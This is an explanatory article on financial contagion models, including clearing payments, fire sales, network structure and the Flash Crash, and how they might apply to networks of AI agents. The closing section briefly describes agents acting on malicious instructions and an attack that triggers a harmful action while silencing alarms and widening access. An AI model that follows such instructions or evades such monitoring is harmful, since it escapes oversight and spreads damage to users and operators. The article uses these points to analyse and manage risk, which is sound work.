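# Financial contagion theory as a model for networks of AI agents

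## How defaults spread through a network of debts

Financial contagion is the spread of failure from one bank to others that were sound before. Economists began to build formal models of it around 2000, and since 2025 researchers have used those models to reason about AI agents, meaning AI systems that take actions such as sending messages or spending money. The main reason, given in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), is that once many agents run on the same underlying model and act on each other, the pressing worry is the whole population rather than any single agent. The term for this in finance is systemic risk, the risk that a whole system fails. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) adopts the term, and *WolfSociety* (2026), a study of harmful agents in financial agent societies, cites several of the economists' papers on bank networks.

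### What a bank owes and what it can lose

A bank's balance sheet compares what the bank has, its assets, with what it owes, its liabilities. Some of the assets are debts that other banks owe it. Defaults can spread through these debts because each is worth only what the other bank can pay.

In a network of four banks, each bank earns 10 from its own investments. It owes 8 to outsiders (depositors, staff, the tax office), who must be paid first, and 30 to other banks, which in turn owe it 30. If everyone pays, each bank receives 40 and pays out 38. The remaining 2 is its buffer, the amount it can lose before it fails. Each bank also has long-term projects, but selling them early brings in nothing, so they don't add to the buffer.

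Now let the earnings of bank 1 fall by 7, from 10 to 3. A buffer of 2 cannot cover that. Bank 1 defaults, which means that it fails to pay a debt in full, and the other banks receive 5 less than it owes them. Any creditor whose share of the 5 is larger than its own buffer defaults as well, and its creditors then face the same problem. (Banks that fail together because they all made the same bad loan have not infected one another. The models below leave that case out.)

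How far defaults spread depends on who owes whom. Three arrangements are common in the literature. In a ring network, each bank owes its full debt of 30 to one other bank, so 1 owes 2, 2 owes 3, 3 owes 4 and 4 owes 1. In a complete network, each bank owes 10 to each of the other three. In the third arrangement, the banks form two separate pairs, with 1 and 2 owing each other 30 and 3 and 4 doing the same.

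### A shortage of cash that nobody foresaw

*Financial Contagion* (Allen and Gale, 2000) treats the ties between banks as insurance. Its model economy has four regions, A to D, and three dates. Savers deposit money at the first date. Some turn out to need it at the second, while the rest can wait for the third. The banks put part of the deposits into a short asset, which is equivalent to cash, and part into a long asset, which grows if they hold it until the third date but loses value if they liquidate it at the second. They hold just enough of the short asset to cover the average number of early withdrawals.

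However, the share of savers who withdraw early varies by region. Allen and Gale use letters for the two possible shares, but suppose they are 60 and 40 percent. When A and C have 60 percent, B and D have 40, and vice versa, so the total stays the same. A region at 60 percent lacks cash for a tenth of its savers, and a region at 40 percent has exactly that much to spare. So the banks swap deposits in advance. A bank in A places a tenth of its deposits with B, B places a tenth with C, C with D, and D with A. Whichever region runs short withdraws its deposit, and the money flows back at the third date. The banks could instead place a twentieth of their deposits in each of the other three regions, or swap deposits within two separate pairs of regions. In ordinary times, all three patterns give savers what a planner free to move cash between regions would give them.

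Allen and Gale then add a state of the world to which everyone had assigned zero probability. In it, regions B, C and D have average demand for cash and A has slightly more. The system as a whole is now short of cash, and moving deposits between banks can't create any. Each bank tries to raise cash as cheaply as possible, first from the short asset, then from its deposits in other regions, and only as a last resort by liquidating the long asset. All the banks therefore call in their deposits at the same time, the withdrawals cancel out, and region A gets no cash from the others.

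It must break into its long asset, but only up to a point. If savers who could wait come to expect less at the third date than they can take out at the second, they too withdraw. The most that a bank can raise without provoking this is Allen and Gale's version of the buffer:

b = r [ x − (1 − ω) c₁ / R ]

Here x is the amount of the long asset the bank holds, and each unit yields r if liquidated early or R if held to the end. ω is the share of savers who need their money early, and c₁ is the payment the bank has promised them. If the extra demand in A is larger than b, the banks in A fail and must liquidate all their assets at once. The short asset keeps its full value, but all of the long asset then yields only r per unit.

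In the ring, region D has its deposits in A and gets back less than A had promised. If that loss is larger than D's buffer, D fails too. C, which has its deposits in D, then takes a bigger loss than D did, because D's long assets have also been liquidated at a loss. The failures continue until all four regions have failed. If each region instead holds deposits in all the others, each of A's neighbours has only half as much deposited in A as D had in the ring. For the same shock and parameters, the loss can then fit inside every buffer, and the crisis stays in A. If the regions are linked in separate pairs, the crisis can reach B but not C or D. It can spread further in the ring than in the pairs because the ring's chain of claims eventually reaches every region, even though each region has a single neighbour in both.

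Allen and Gale find that letting banks refuse each other's withdrawals changes nothing, because a refusal leaves A just as short as an offsetting withdrawal does. If banks lent to each other after the shortage appeared, instead of holding deposits in each other beforehand, the other regions would be protected. This would not save A, because nobody would lend below the cost of liquidating the long asset. In practice, lenders may also be unable to tell an unlucky bank from a badly run one. The argument is weaker in its assumption that the crisis has zero probability. Allen and Gale believe that the result survives when banks give the crisis some small chance, but they do not extend the theory to the general case. They also concede that banks might still choose a ring in complete markets, which allow them to spread their deposits but do not require it.

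### Working out who can pay

Payments are harder to work out in an arbitrary network of debts than among four identical regions, because what one bank can pay depends on what a second pays it, which depends on a third, which may depend on the first. Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, showed how to find all the payments at once under three rules. No bank pays more than it has. A bank's shareholders get nothing until its creditors are paid in full. If a bank cannot pay in full, its creditors share what it has in proportion to what it owes each of them.

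Write Dᵢ for the total debts of bank i, eᵢ for its income from outside the network, and sⱼᵢ for the share of bank j's debts that it owes to bank i. The payments pᵢ must then satisfy, for every bank at the same time,

pᵢ = min { Dᵢ , eᵢ + Σⱼ sⱼᵢ pⱼ }

A bank pays what it owes or what it has, whichever is less. A set of payments that meets this condition for every bank is called a set of clearing payments.

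Such a set always exists, and the reason is simple. When any bank pays more, no other bank becomes able to pay less. So begin by supposing that everyone pays in full, and compute what each bank could really pay on that assumption. The figures can only stay put or fall. Compute again from the new figures, and they fall or stay put again. As they can never go below zero they settle down, and where they settle the equation holds. This procedure gives the largest clearing payments, and working upwards from zero gives the smallest. (Tarski's fixed-point theorem, a general result about order-preserving maps, guarantees both.)

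The largest and smallest solutions can differ. If two banks owe each other 10 and have no other income, both can pay 10 or both can pay nothing, and either outcome is consistent. Mild conditions rule this out, for instance that every bank has some income from outside the network. When there are several solutions, the payments depend on who does the clearing. Besting, Hoefer and Huth (2026), in *Computing Tarski Fixed Points in Financial Networks*, point out that a central authority would pick the largest payments, but banks that pay bit by bit, as money reaches them, end up at the smallest. They also give a fast method for computing the smallest payments.

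Repeatedly recomputing payments can take infinitely many rounds to reach the exact answer. Eisenberg and Noe avoid this with the fictitious default algorithm, which they set out in a June 1999 draft attached to a US Securities and Exchange Commission memorandum, Bleicher (2010), *Meeting with Bloomberg LP*. The algorithm first assumes that every bank pays in full and identifies the banks that cannot. It then holds the others at full payment and solves a system of linear equations for the banks in default. If this pushes new banks into default, it adds them to the list and solves again. Each round adds at least one bank or ends the search, so n banks need at most n rounds, whereas checking every possible set of defaulters could mean solving up to 2ⁿ systems of equations.

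The ring of four banks, after bank 1 has lost 7, shows the rounds at work. (The outsiders' prior claim of 8 is a later addition to the model, but here it only means subtracting 8 first.)

1. Suppose that all four pay 30. Bank 1 has 3 + 30 = 33, hands 8 to the outsiders and has 25 left. It defaults.
2. With 25 coming from bank 1, bank 2 has 10 + 25 − 8 = 27. It defaults.
3. With 27 coming from bank 2, bank 3 has 29. It defaults, by a margin of 1.
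4. With 29 coming from bank 3, bank 4 has 31, pays its 30 and keeps 1. No new default occurs, and the search ends.

The clearing payments are 25, 27, 29 and 30. Eisenberg and Noe treat the round in which a bank drops out as a measure of its health. Bank 1 is insolvent whatever the others do, while bank 3 fails only because bank 2 has failed. They mention that the same answer can be found by looking for the largest total payment that the banks' means allow. Kuwait's monetary authorities used this method to clear the debts left by the crash of the al-Manakh market.

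The model is still the standard one, and Besting and colleagues note that the European Central Bank has used it in stress tests. *Clearing Sections of Lattice Liability Networks* (Ghrist, Gould and colleagues, 2025) lists several of the model's limits: the network is fixed, asset values are certain and no bank acts strategically. But the paper also stresses how little the existence proof requires. Payments need not be linear or even continuous, as long as receiving more never makes a bank pay less. On that basis, the paper extends the model to supply chains and networks of permissions.

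### When one loss exceeds all the buffers together

We can work out who defaults in a given network from its clearing payments, but this does not yet show which kind of network is safest. Economists disagreed about that. Allen and Gale's work favoured dense connections, because many creditors then share each loss. Others modelled contagion between banks as an epidemic, in which every additional contact is another route for infection. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015) showed in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* that both views can be right, depending on the size of the loss.

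To compare networks fairly they look at regular ones, in which all banks have the same total claims and the same total debts. They also give each bank debts to outsiders who rank ahead of the other banks. With earnings z, outside debts v and debts of y to other banks, a bank's total payment to the others is

x = max { 0 , min { y , z + (payments received) − v } }

A bank that cannot pay its outside creditors in full pays the other banks nothing, and the outside creditors absorb the remaining loss.

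If a is normal earnings, a healthy bank's surplus is a − v. Acemoglu and colleagues derive a threshold of n(a − v), the number of banks times the surplus of each, which in the example is 4 × 2 = 8. Their results apply when one bank suffers a loss, early sales bring in nothing, and debts between banks are large enough for contagion to be possible. For a loss below the threshold, the complete network is the most stable of all regular networks and the ring is the least (Proposition 4). For a loss above it, the complete network and the ring are both the least stable, and a network with a group of banks only weakly tied to the rest is strictly more stable than either (Proposition 6). These rankings hold for both the expected number of defaults and the worst case.

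Their payment rule gives these results for losses of 7 and 9 at bank 1:

| Network | Loss | Payments of banks 1, 2, 3, 4 | Defaults | Shortfall of the outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 7 | 25, 27, 29, 30 | 3 | 0 |
| Complete | 7 | 25, 30, 30, 30 | 1 | 0 |
| Two pairs | 7 | 0, 2, 30, 30 | 2 | 3 |
| Ring | 9 | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Complete | 9 | 0, 6, 6, 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Two pairs | 9 | 0, 2, 30, 30 | 2 | 5 |

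If bank 1 loses 7 in the complete network, it falls short by 5 and each of its three creditors loses 1.67, which a buffer of 2 can absorb. If bank 1 loses 9, it falls short by 7, each creditor loses 2.33, and all three fail at once.

The loss has grown by only 2, yet in the ring bank 4 now pays 6 instead of 30. The payments fall this far because the debts form a circle. Bank 1 passes on 7 less than it receives, and the other three can add back only 2 each, or 6 in all. Each trip round the ring therefore takes another 1 off every payment, until bank 1 pays nothing and the outsiders bear the missing 1. With a loss of 7, the three healthy banks can more than cover what bank 1 holds back, so the decline stops. With a loss of exactly 8, they can add back just as much as bank 1 holds back, and the clearing payments are no longer unique, since 24, 26, 28 and 30 satisfy the equations and so do 0,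 2, 4 and 6. The economists call this switch a form of phase transition, an abrupt change in behaviour as some quantity crosses a threshold. The result confirmed a conjecture by Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England, who in 2009 had described dense financial networks as "robust-yet-fragile".

Acemoglu and colleagues explain the reversal by two shock absorbers. The first is the surplus of the healthy banks, which a complete network uses in full because every bank's surplus of 2 helps absorb the loss. The second is the outsiders' claim on the failing bank. Outsiders lose money only after that bank has stopped paying other banks altogether, and in a dense network this happens only once every other bank's surplus is gone. In separate pairs it happens much sooner. A pair has a combined surplus of only 4, which is less than either loss, so the outsiders lose 3 or 5 while banks 3 and 4 lose nothing.

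So the pairs are safer for banks partly because depositors and other outsiders lose more. Under the paper's measure of welfare, this loss is only a transfer, and the waste comes from the long-term project that each defaulting bank has to abandon. A supervisor whose first duty is to depositors could well rank the networks differently.

Scaling up all debts between banks also makes any regular network more fragile (Proposition 3). If the four banks had owed each other only 6 apiece, bank 4 in the ring could still have paid in full after a loss of 9. Several simultaneous losses work like one large one. If p banks each suffer a loss, the threshold for each loss is n(a − v)/p, so in the example two losses of 5 already exceed the threshold. If banks can recover something by selling part of their projects early, the sharp switch becomes a range of losses over which the complete network is still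 better than the ring but may be worse than a weakly connected network.

For less symmetric networks, the paper defines a harmonic distance from each bank to the failing one. This is the average number of steps needed to reach the failing bank by moving repeatedly from a bank to one of its debtors, with larger debts more likely to be followed. In the ring, banks 2, 3 and 4 are at distances 1, 2 and 3 from bank 1. In the complete network, all three are at distance 3. Multiplying each distance by the surplus of 2 gives the payments in the table for a loss of 9: 2, 4 and 6 in the ring, and 6 for each bank in the complete network. To avoid default, a bank would need this product to reach its debt of 30, which requires a distance of 15. In a network of four, only a bank with very weak ties to bank 1, or none, is that far away. The paper concludes that standard measures of how central a bank is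 can identify the wrong institutions as dangerous. It also warns regulators that caps on what one bank may owe another are sensible against small losses but can do harm if losses turn out to be large.

All of this depends on the fact that a debt has a maximum repayment. A bank that does well pays only the 30 it owes, while a bank that does badly pays less, so one bank's good year does not make up for another's bad one in their creditors' accounts. Acemoglu and colleagues contrast this with their earlier work on industries that supply one another, where gains and losses both pass along the links in proportion. When interactions are linear in this way, good and bad shocks cancel in the same way whatever the pattern of links, and the ring, which is fragile in a network of debts, is as stable as any other regular network. They write that the part a network plays in contagion "crucially depends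 on the nature of economic interactions" between its members.

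## Fire sales, similarity and hubs in real markets

In all the models so far, failure spreads through unpaid debts. Economists found that such debts explained less of the 2007 to 2009 crisis than many people had assumed. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008, traders believed it was a party to around $5 trillion of credit default swaps (contracts that insure the buyer against a borrower's default). Haldane (2009), in *Rethinking the financial network*, put the net payouts on Lehman's swaps at only about $5 billion. Yet in the seven months after the failure, the International Monetary Fund cut its forecast of world growth for 2009 by more than 5 percentage points.

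Most of the harm spread by other routes, which Glasserman and Young (2016) describe in their survey *Contagion in Financial Networks*. The most important direct casualty was the Reserve Primary Fund, a money-market fund that held Lehman's debt. Its liquidation frightened investors into withdrawing money from other money-market funds, including some that held no Lehman debt. These funds were a major source of short-term loans, and lenders everywhere then hoarded cash.

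The insurer AIG came closer to the textbook cascade, since it had guaranteed pools of mortgage assets for several large banks. But in many cases those pools had not lost enough to trigger a payment. AIG ran out of money because the banks demanded collateral as the guarantees looked more and more likely to be needed. The US government then paid the banks, so nobody knows how far AIG's default would have spread.

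### How far unpaid debts can carry a failure

Glasserman and Young (2013), in *How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?*, had already asked how likely a cascade through debts is when nobody has a map of who owes whom. They use Eisenberg and Noe's clearing payments, with all of a bank's creditors ranking equally. Suppose that a loss X hits bank i alone. Write wᵢ for the bank's buffer and βᵢ for the share of its debts that it owes to other financial institutions. The loss can bring down every bank in some group D only if

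X ≥ wᵢ + (1/βᵢ) Σⱼ wⱼ

where the sum runs over the banks in D. Bank i absorbs the first wᵢ itself. Of the rest, only the share βᵢ falls on other institutions, and this has to use up every buffer in the group. Bank i also cannot lose more than its outside assets cᵢ. If the buffers in D add up to more than βᵢ(cᵢ − wᵢ), contagion from i to the whole of D is therefore impossible, whatever the network looks like.

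In one of Glasserman and Young's examples, a hub bank has outside assets of 150. It owes 100 to outsiders and 10 to each of four smaller banks, which leaves it a buffer of 10. Each small bank has a buffer of 5. The small banks hold 2/7 of the hub's debt, so they bear 2/7 of any loss beyond its buffer. The hub would therefore have to lose 10 + 3.5 × 20 = 80, more than half its outside assets, to bring them all down. The five banks could also fail separately, if the hub lost 10 and each small bank lost 5 on its own outside assets. Glasserman and Young prove for a wide range of loss distributions that, if all banks hold equal outside assets, separate failures are at least as likely as contagion in any network. The proof assumes that losses strike banks independently, which understates the chance of separate failures because bad losses tend to arrive together. The result can fail when extreme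 losses are fairly common.

Glasserman and Young also apply the bound to the 50 largest banks in a 2011 European stress test. On average, these banks owed about 15 percent of their debts to other financial institutions, and a typical one could not cause a group of others to fail if the group's combined buffers exceeded 3.2 times its own. They conclude that a large loss from contagion needs another channel, such as forced sales or a collapse of confidence.

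Acemoglu and colleagues answer in a footnote that this model has no outside creditors who rank ahead of the banks, which implicitly limits the size of the shock and therefore contagion. In the earlier four-bank example, each bank has a buffer of 2 and owes 38, of which 30 is to other banks. If all creditors rank equally, bank 1 must lose at least 2 + (38/30) × 6 = 9.6 to bring down the other three. The threshold was 8 when outsiders ranked first. A loss of 9 in the complete network therefore ruins only bank 1 if creditors rank equally, but all four banks if outsiders are paid first. Glasserman and Young doubt that outsiders do rank ahead of banks, because banks and households both hold bank debt and deposits.

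### Forced selling

A fire sale can happen even if banks owe each other nothing. A bank with assets of 100 and debts of 90, for example, has a buffer of 10, called equity. It holds assets worth ten times its equity, the most its regulator or lenders allow. If the price of the assets falls by 2 percent, they are worth 98 and equity drops to 8. The bank can then hold only 80 in assets, so it must sell 18, nine times its loss, and use the proceeds to repay debt.

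Now suppose ten such banks hold the same asset, and every 100 of sales lowers its price by 1 percent. For simplicity, assume the banks sell at the old price and the fall then applies to whatever they still hold.

| Round | Fall in price | Loss per bank | Equity left | Each bank sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the original shock) | 2.0% | 2.00 | 8.00 | 18.0 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 1.44 | 6.56 | 13.0 |
| 3 | 1.3% | 0.85 | 5.71 | 7.7 |
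| 4 | 0.8% | 0.44 | 5.27 | 3.9 |

The selling dies out when each bank has just under 5 of equity left. A 2 percent shock has cost every bank half its buffer, and the price has fallen by more than 6 percent in all. A bank selling alone would have lowered the price by only 0.18 percent in the second round and kept equity of about 7.8. The losses spread even though no bank owes another anything or acts unreasonably. If prices were twice as sensitive to sales, the ten banks would each end up with less than 1 of equity.

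In *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (2011), Haldane and May consider falling asset prices "almost surely more important" than defaults in spreading shocks. Losses from a default weaken with each wave as creditors share them, whereas a fire sale gets worse as it spreads because each additional bank in trouble pushes the price down further for everyone.

The danger comes from the banks' similarity, which is usually in each bank's own interest. Haldane and May illustrate this with N banks and N unrelated assets, each of which has a small probability e of falling far enough to ruin a bank that holds nothing else. If every bank holds a different asset, each fails with probability e and all fail together with probability eᴺ. If every bank instead spreads its money evenly over all N assets, each fails with probability Nᴺeᴺ/N!, and because the banks are identical, they all fail together. With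 three banks and e = 1 percent, diversifying cuts each bank's risk of failure from 1 in 100 to 4.5 in a million, but raises the risk that all three fail from 1 in a million to 4.5 in a million. Both risks of joint failure are tiny because the example assumes unrelated assets, whereas assets tend to fall together in a real crisis.

Whether diversity is safer can depend on how much firms borrow. Glasserman and Young's survey describes a model by Chen, Iyengar and Moallemi in which firms that borrow little amplify a price shock least when they all hold the same assets, while firms that borrow heavily amplify it least when they form two groups with no assets in common.

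### What bankers took from ecologists

Ecologists had met a similar puzzle decades earlier. Until about 1970, most thought complex ecosystems were more stable, because any species that grew too numerous would have enough enemies to keep it in check. Robert May then studied random assemblies of species, each of which would be stable by itself. As Haldane and May restate his result, a large assembly abruptly becomes unstable once ma² exceeds 1, where m is the average number of links per species and a is their average strength. With an average of four links per species, that happens once the average strength exceeds one half. Ecologists have since looked for the special structures that let real food webs survive despite their complexity.

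May, Levin and Sugihara extended the search to finance in *Ecology for bankers*, published in February 2008, seven months before Lehman failed. They argue that feedbacks and hidden links within a system can flip it from one state to another. The trigger may be trivial, even a rumour, and recovery is typically much slower than the collapse. They compare bank supervision with fisheries management, which dealt with one species at a time for half a century but is now shifting to managing whole ecosystems after several fisheries collapsed.

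They were most interested in two structural features. The first is modularity, the division of a system into parts with few links between them, which can limit the spread of damage as firebreaks do in a forest. They warned that modularity can also do harm in finance, where the wrong divisions can stop cash from reaching the banks that need it, as happened in the bank runs that led to the Great Depression. The second is a pattern in which large members connect mainly to small ones. It appears in networks of plants and their pollinators and in Fedwire, the system through which US banks pay each other.

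On an average day, just over 5,000 banks used Fedwire and made around 700,000 transfers. Only about 0.3 percent of all possible pairs of banks dealt with each other. The average bank had links to 15 others, but most had only a few, while a small number of hubs had thousands. Just 66 banks accounted for 75 percent of the value transferred. The article's main text gives their share of all banks as under 0.1 percent, but 66 out of 5,000 is more than 1 percent. May and colleagues doubted that payments were the right network to study, because they thought a map of payments might miss how fear and asset values spread through balance sheets and gossip.

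When a network has hubs, supervisors can't infer from a quiet period that it is stable. If one Fedwire bank fails at random, it is probably a small one with few links, so its failure barely affects the rest. A network can survive many such failures and still collapse when a hub fails. Haldane therefore took little comfort from the calm decade before 2007, when trouble had mostly struck the periphery.

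Haldane blamed the crisis on growing complexity and growing homogeneity. As evidence of complexity, the speech cites data on the cross-border assets and liabilities of 18 countries between 1985 and 2005. The nodes, which represent each country's total holdings and debts, grew roughly 14-fold, and the links between them grew roughly 6-fold. The average path between two countries fell from 1.55 steps to 1.37. If no two countries were more than two steps apart, the share of pairs with a direct link rose from 45 to 63 percent.

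These figures are for countries, and Haldane only supposes that banks followed the same pattern. The speech's emphasis on hubs also fits poorly with its own table, in which skewness, a measure of how lopsided the distribution of links is, fell from 7.4 in 1985 to 3.1 in 2005.

Complexity also hid risks. A bank that bought insurance from another bank had to worry about that bank's trading partners, and about their partners too. Some investors bought securities made from slices of other securities, which were themselves made from pools of mortgages. Haldane calculated in a speech that an investor would have had to read over a billion pages to understand the most layered kind. His calculation mistakenly multiplies the pages of one prospectus by the pages of another. The correct total from the speech's figures is about 3.8 million pages, which is still too many for any investor to read.

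Financial firms became more alike as they copied whatever was earning most and managed their risks with the same models under the same international rules, Basel II. Between 2004 and 2007, the returns of banks, insurers and hedge funds had average correlations above 0.9, where 1 would mean lockstep. Haldane again draws a comparison with coastal ecosystems, where as few as 10 percent of fish species have collapsed in species-rich waters, against up to 60 percent in species-poor ones. When trouble came, the similar firms protected themselves in similar ways, by hoarding cash and dumping assets. Unlike staying at home in an epidemic, which helps to contain the disease, hoarding cash spreads the trouble, because a bank that stops lending passes its shortage on to others.

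The first of Haldane's three remedies is to map the network. Supervisors had data on banks but little on the links between them, which Haldane compares to studying an electricity grid without knowing where the power lines run. Tracing money from one firm to the next might have led them to AIG, which was probably within two or three steps of most of the world's largest institutions in early 2007.

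The second is to protect the "super-spreaders", the few institutions that can infect many others, much as doctors vaccinate the people most likely to pass on a disease. Regulators had not done this. Large banks held no more capital relative to their risks than small ones did, and by a simpler measure they may have held less.

The third is to simplify the structure. A central counterparty is a clearing house that stands between the two sides of every trade, so that each firm deals only with the clearing house instead of a long chain of other firms. Firms can also cancel claims that offset one another, which had already removed up to 30 percent of outstanding credit default swaps. But a clearing house is a hub connected to every firm, and Haldane concedes that the benefits depend on its being impregnable. May and colleagues are less hopeful about redesign in general. They quote a report from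 a joint project of the US National Academies and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which describes robustness in finance as "something that emerges; it cannot be engineered".

### Real losses and toy models

The economist Arnold Kling objected on Econlib (2009) that Haldane's story makes the crisis look like pure panic, as if the main firms' balance sheets had been basically sound. Kling leaned towards thinking that the losses were real, and remarked that policy-makers tended to prefer the panic explanation. The post offers no data, but the US savings and loan failures of the 1980s lend it some support. Hundreds of these institutions failed, at a cost of about $160 billion. They had almost no debts to each other, but they had made the same bets on interest rates and property.

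This objection weakens Haldane's claim that the original shock was modest, but not his argument about homogeneity, which describes similar firms holding similar bad assets. Fire sales also make it hard to separate panic from real loss. In the example above, the first 2 percent drop may reflect bad loans and the next 4 percent forced selling, but an accountant at one of the banks would see a single fall in price.

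The physicist Neil Johnson attacked the method itself. His *Proposing policy by analogy is risky*, printed in *Nature* in 2011 alongside Haldane and May's article, compares their models to paper planes, which are good for explaining flight but not for carrying passengers. A tiny change in the definition of a link or an infection can make a stable model unstable. In markets, firms and their links also change as fast as shocks travel, which models of food webs and diseases do not allow for. Johnson wanted rigorous statistical tests of the models against financial data before anyone based policy on them. The economist Thomas Lux replied on the same pages that regulators had no better theory, since standard economics had studied single banks and ignored the interactions between them. But Lux also wanted better data and agreed that research had to go beyond toy models.

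Later evidence supports Johnson's warning. One change in the order of payment moves the threshold in the four-bank example from 8 to 9.6, and Glasserman and Young report in their survey that empirical work has found no compelling link between the usual network measures and financial stability. In Germany, for example, banks that were more central in the network had a lower risk of default. Haldane had hoped that such measures might in time replace the risk models banks were using. The case for larger capital buffers at the biggest banks depends much less on these measures. A study of Dutch banks found that the most connected ones held buffers only a third to a half as large as those of other banks, which is worrying even without a theory of networks.

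### When programs do the selling

In the first week of August 2007, many hedge funds that traded by mathematical rules suffered large losses within days. Glasserman and Young recount that some of them needed cash, perhaps after losing money on mortgage securities, and sold US shares because they could sell those fastest. Algorithms at other funds began selling too, and the losses spread from one type of strategy to the next. Unlike the assets in an ordinary fire sale, these shares were easy to sell. The funds lost money because they held similar positions and followed similar rules.

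The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 is the market event that writers on AI agents cite most often. US share indices were already down about 4 percent that afternoon when, within minutes, they dropped another 5 to 6 percent and recovered almost as quickly. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the sequence in a joint report that September.

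At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long. They soon began to sell as well, and with few other buyers, they passed the contracts back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 net. This trading raised the volume, which made the mutual fund's program sell faster. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then halted trading in the contract for five seconds, after which the price steadied and began to climb.

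In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, and said that this had contributed to the crash. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, examined the trading records of individual accounts and concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash. In an earlier version of the paper, they had said that these traders' response to the heavy selling made prices swing more. The traders' programs did not change their behaviour when prices fell, so a regulator watching them on the days before would have seen much the same pattern of trading without a crash.

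## Which parts of the theory carry over to AI agents

Models of financial contagion apply directly to AI agents that hold or owe money. For agents that only pass on messages, code or instructions, the models are an analogy, and some of the most important parts of that analogy fail.

### Agents that hold or owe money

An agent that trades shares or buys services on credit has assets and debts, as a bank does. Clearing payments depend only on who owes what, and forced selling lowers prices by the same amount whether people or programs do it. AI could still make a market more fragile by making its traders more alike.

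Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, model a market in which AI traders make some of the same mistakes because they share part of their information, and their predictions affect the values they are trying to predict. Losses in a crash then grow by a factor of 1/(1 − r), where r increases with the share of investors who use AI, the similarity of their signals and how strongly their predictions affect values. Without this feedback, r is zero, and shared mistakes make prices noisier but not crashes deeper. A slow rise in the pressure to adopt AI can also shift the market abruptly from varied strategies to a monoculture.

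Meng and Chen estimate that r is between 0.15 and 0.35, which would make crash losses 18 to 54 percent larger. They use the quarterly holdings that 10,957 investment managers reported to US regulators between 2013 and 2024. The range is tentative because they infer AI use from how similar the managers' holdings have become, and the data contain few crises. They also write that the market loses depth as AI use spreads, which would mean that each trade moves the price more, but in their equations each trade moves it less.

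### Agents that pass on information

Applying the bank models to agents without money requires a counterpart for each term. The ratings below come from comparing how banks and agents work, and no experiment has measured them.

| In finance | Among agents | How good the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | An agent | Fair. Both depend on others, but an operator can copy or restart an agent cheaply. |
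| Debt | One agent's reliance on another's output | Poor. A debt has a maximum, while a wrong instruction can do harm of any size. |
| Buffer | Checks, limited permissions, ways to undo an action | Poor. Capital absorbs any loss up to its own size, while a check catches some errors and misses others. |
| Default | An agent acts on an error or a malicious instruction | Fair. Creditors notice a missed payment, but a faulty agent may seem to work normally. |
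| Fire sale | Many agents react to trouble in a way that worsens it, for instance by all retrying an overloaded service | Good if the agents share something scarce. Otherwise nothing plays the part of the falling price. |
| Hub | An agent that directs many others | Good. Its failure can reach all of them within one step. |

The most serious problem with the analogy is that debts and buffers have no close counterpart in networks of AI agents. When a bank defaults on a total of 10 owed equally to ten creditors, each loses 1, which a modest buffer can absorb. But when an agent sends a wrong figure to ten other agents, each receives the whole error.

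This argument is based on the models, not on experiments. If it is right, it removes the main case for dense networks. Agents that trust whatever they receive don't divide an error among themselves the way the creditors in the four-bank example divided a loss, so an extra link only gives the error another route. Models that treat bank contagion as an epidemic are therefore closer to these agents than Allen and Gale's model is.

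Suppose each agent passes an error to 4 others, and each of those acts on it with probability 0.2. One faulty agent then produces 0.8 new ones on average, those produce 0.64, and so on. The error dies out after affecting an average of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 agents, including the first. If each agent instead passes the error to 8 others, one faulty agent produces 1.6 new ones on average. The error still dies out by chance about three times in ten, but otherwise it keeps spreading until it runs out of agents to reach. The threshold of one new faulty agent per faulty agent doesn't depend on the size of the original error, whereas the threshold for banks depends on how the original loss compares with the combined buffers.

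Extra links become useful again if agents check one another. An agent might ask three others a yes-or-no question and go with the majority answer. If each of the three is wrong 10 percent of the time and they err independently, the majority is wrong only 2.8 percent of the time. If they all run on the same model and make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 10 percent of the time, no better than a single agent.

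### What bank supervision can lend

The most complete formal application of the theory to AI agents is *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, by Sriram Nagaraj of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Seung Jung Lee of the Federal Reserve Board. They start with the rules banks follow when relying on mathematical models that may be wrong, and ask which of those rules would work for agents.

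The organisational rules carry over almost unchanged. A firm can keep a register of its AI agents, as a bank does for its models, and rank the agents by how long they act without review, how much they can affect and whether anyone can undo their actions. The team that runs an agent can check it first, followed by a separate risk team and then the auditors.

The standard formula for credit losses carries over to AI agents in form only. A bank's expected loss on a loan is the probability of default, times the fraction it would then lose, times the amount outstanding. Nagaraj and Lee replace these with the probability of a harmful action, its severity, and its "blast radius", meaning how much the agent can reach. One attack can raise all three together, since an attacker who triggers the harmful action may also silence the alarms and gain wider access. Multiplying the three averages then underestimates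 the expected loss. In their worked example, the true figure is 2.1 times as high.

They calculate the probability of a harmful action as 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ, where h is the risk at each step and T is the number of steps before a human looks. If h is 0.1 percent, the probability is 9.5 percent after 100 steps and 18.1 percent after 200. (They write that doubling the number of steps more than doubles the risk, but their formula gives slightly less than double.)

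Nagaraj and Lee argue that bank capital does not transfer to AI agents at all. Capital works because losses and buffers are both measured in money, but an agent may leak a customer record, misdirect a payment and break a regulation in the same session, and there is no agreed way to measure all three harms in one unit. Capital can also cover any loss, wherever it arises, whereas an hour of human review cannot replace a backup. Finally, capital can replace lost money after the fact, but nothing can make a leaked dataset private again. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that for irreversible harm, the only substitute for a buffer is to make the harmful action impossible beforehand.

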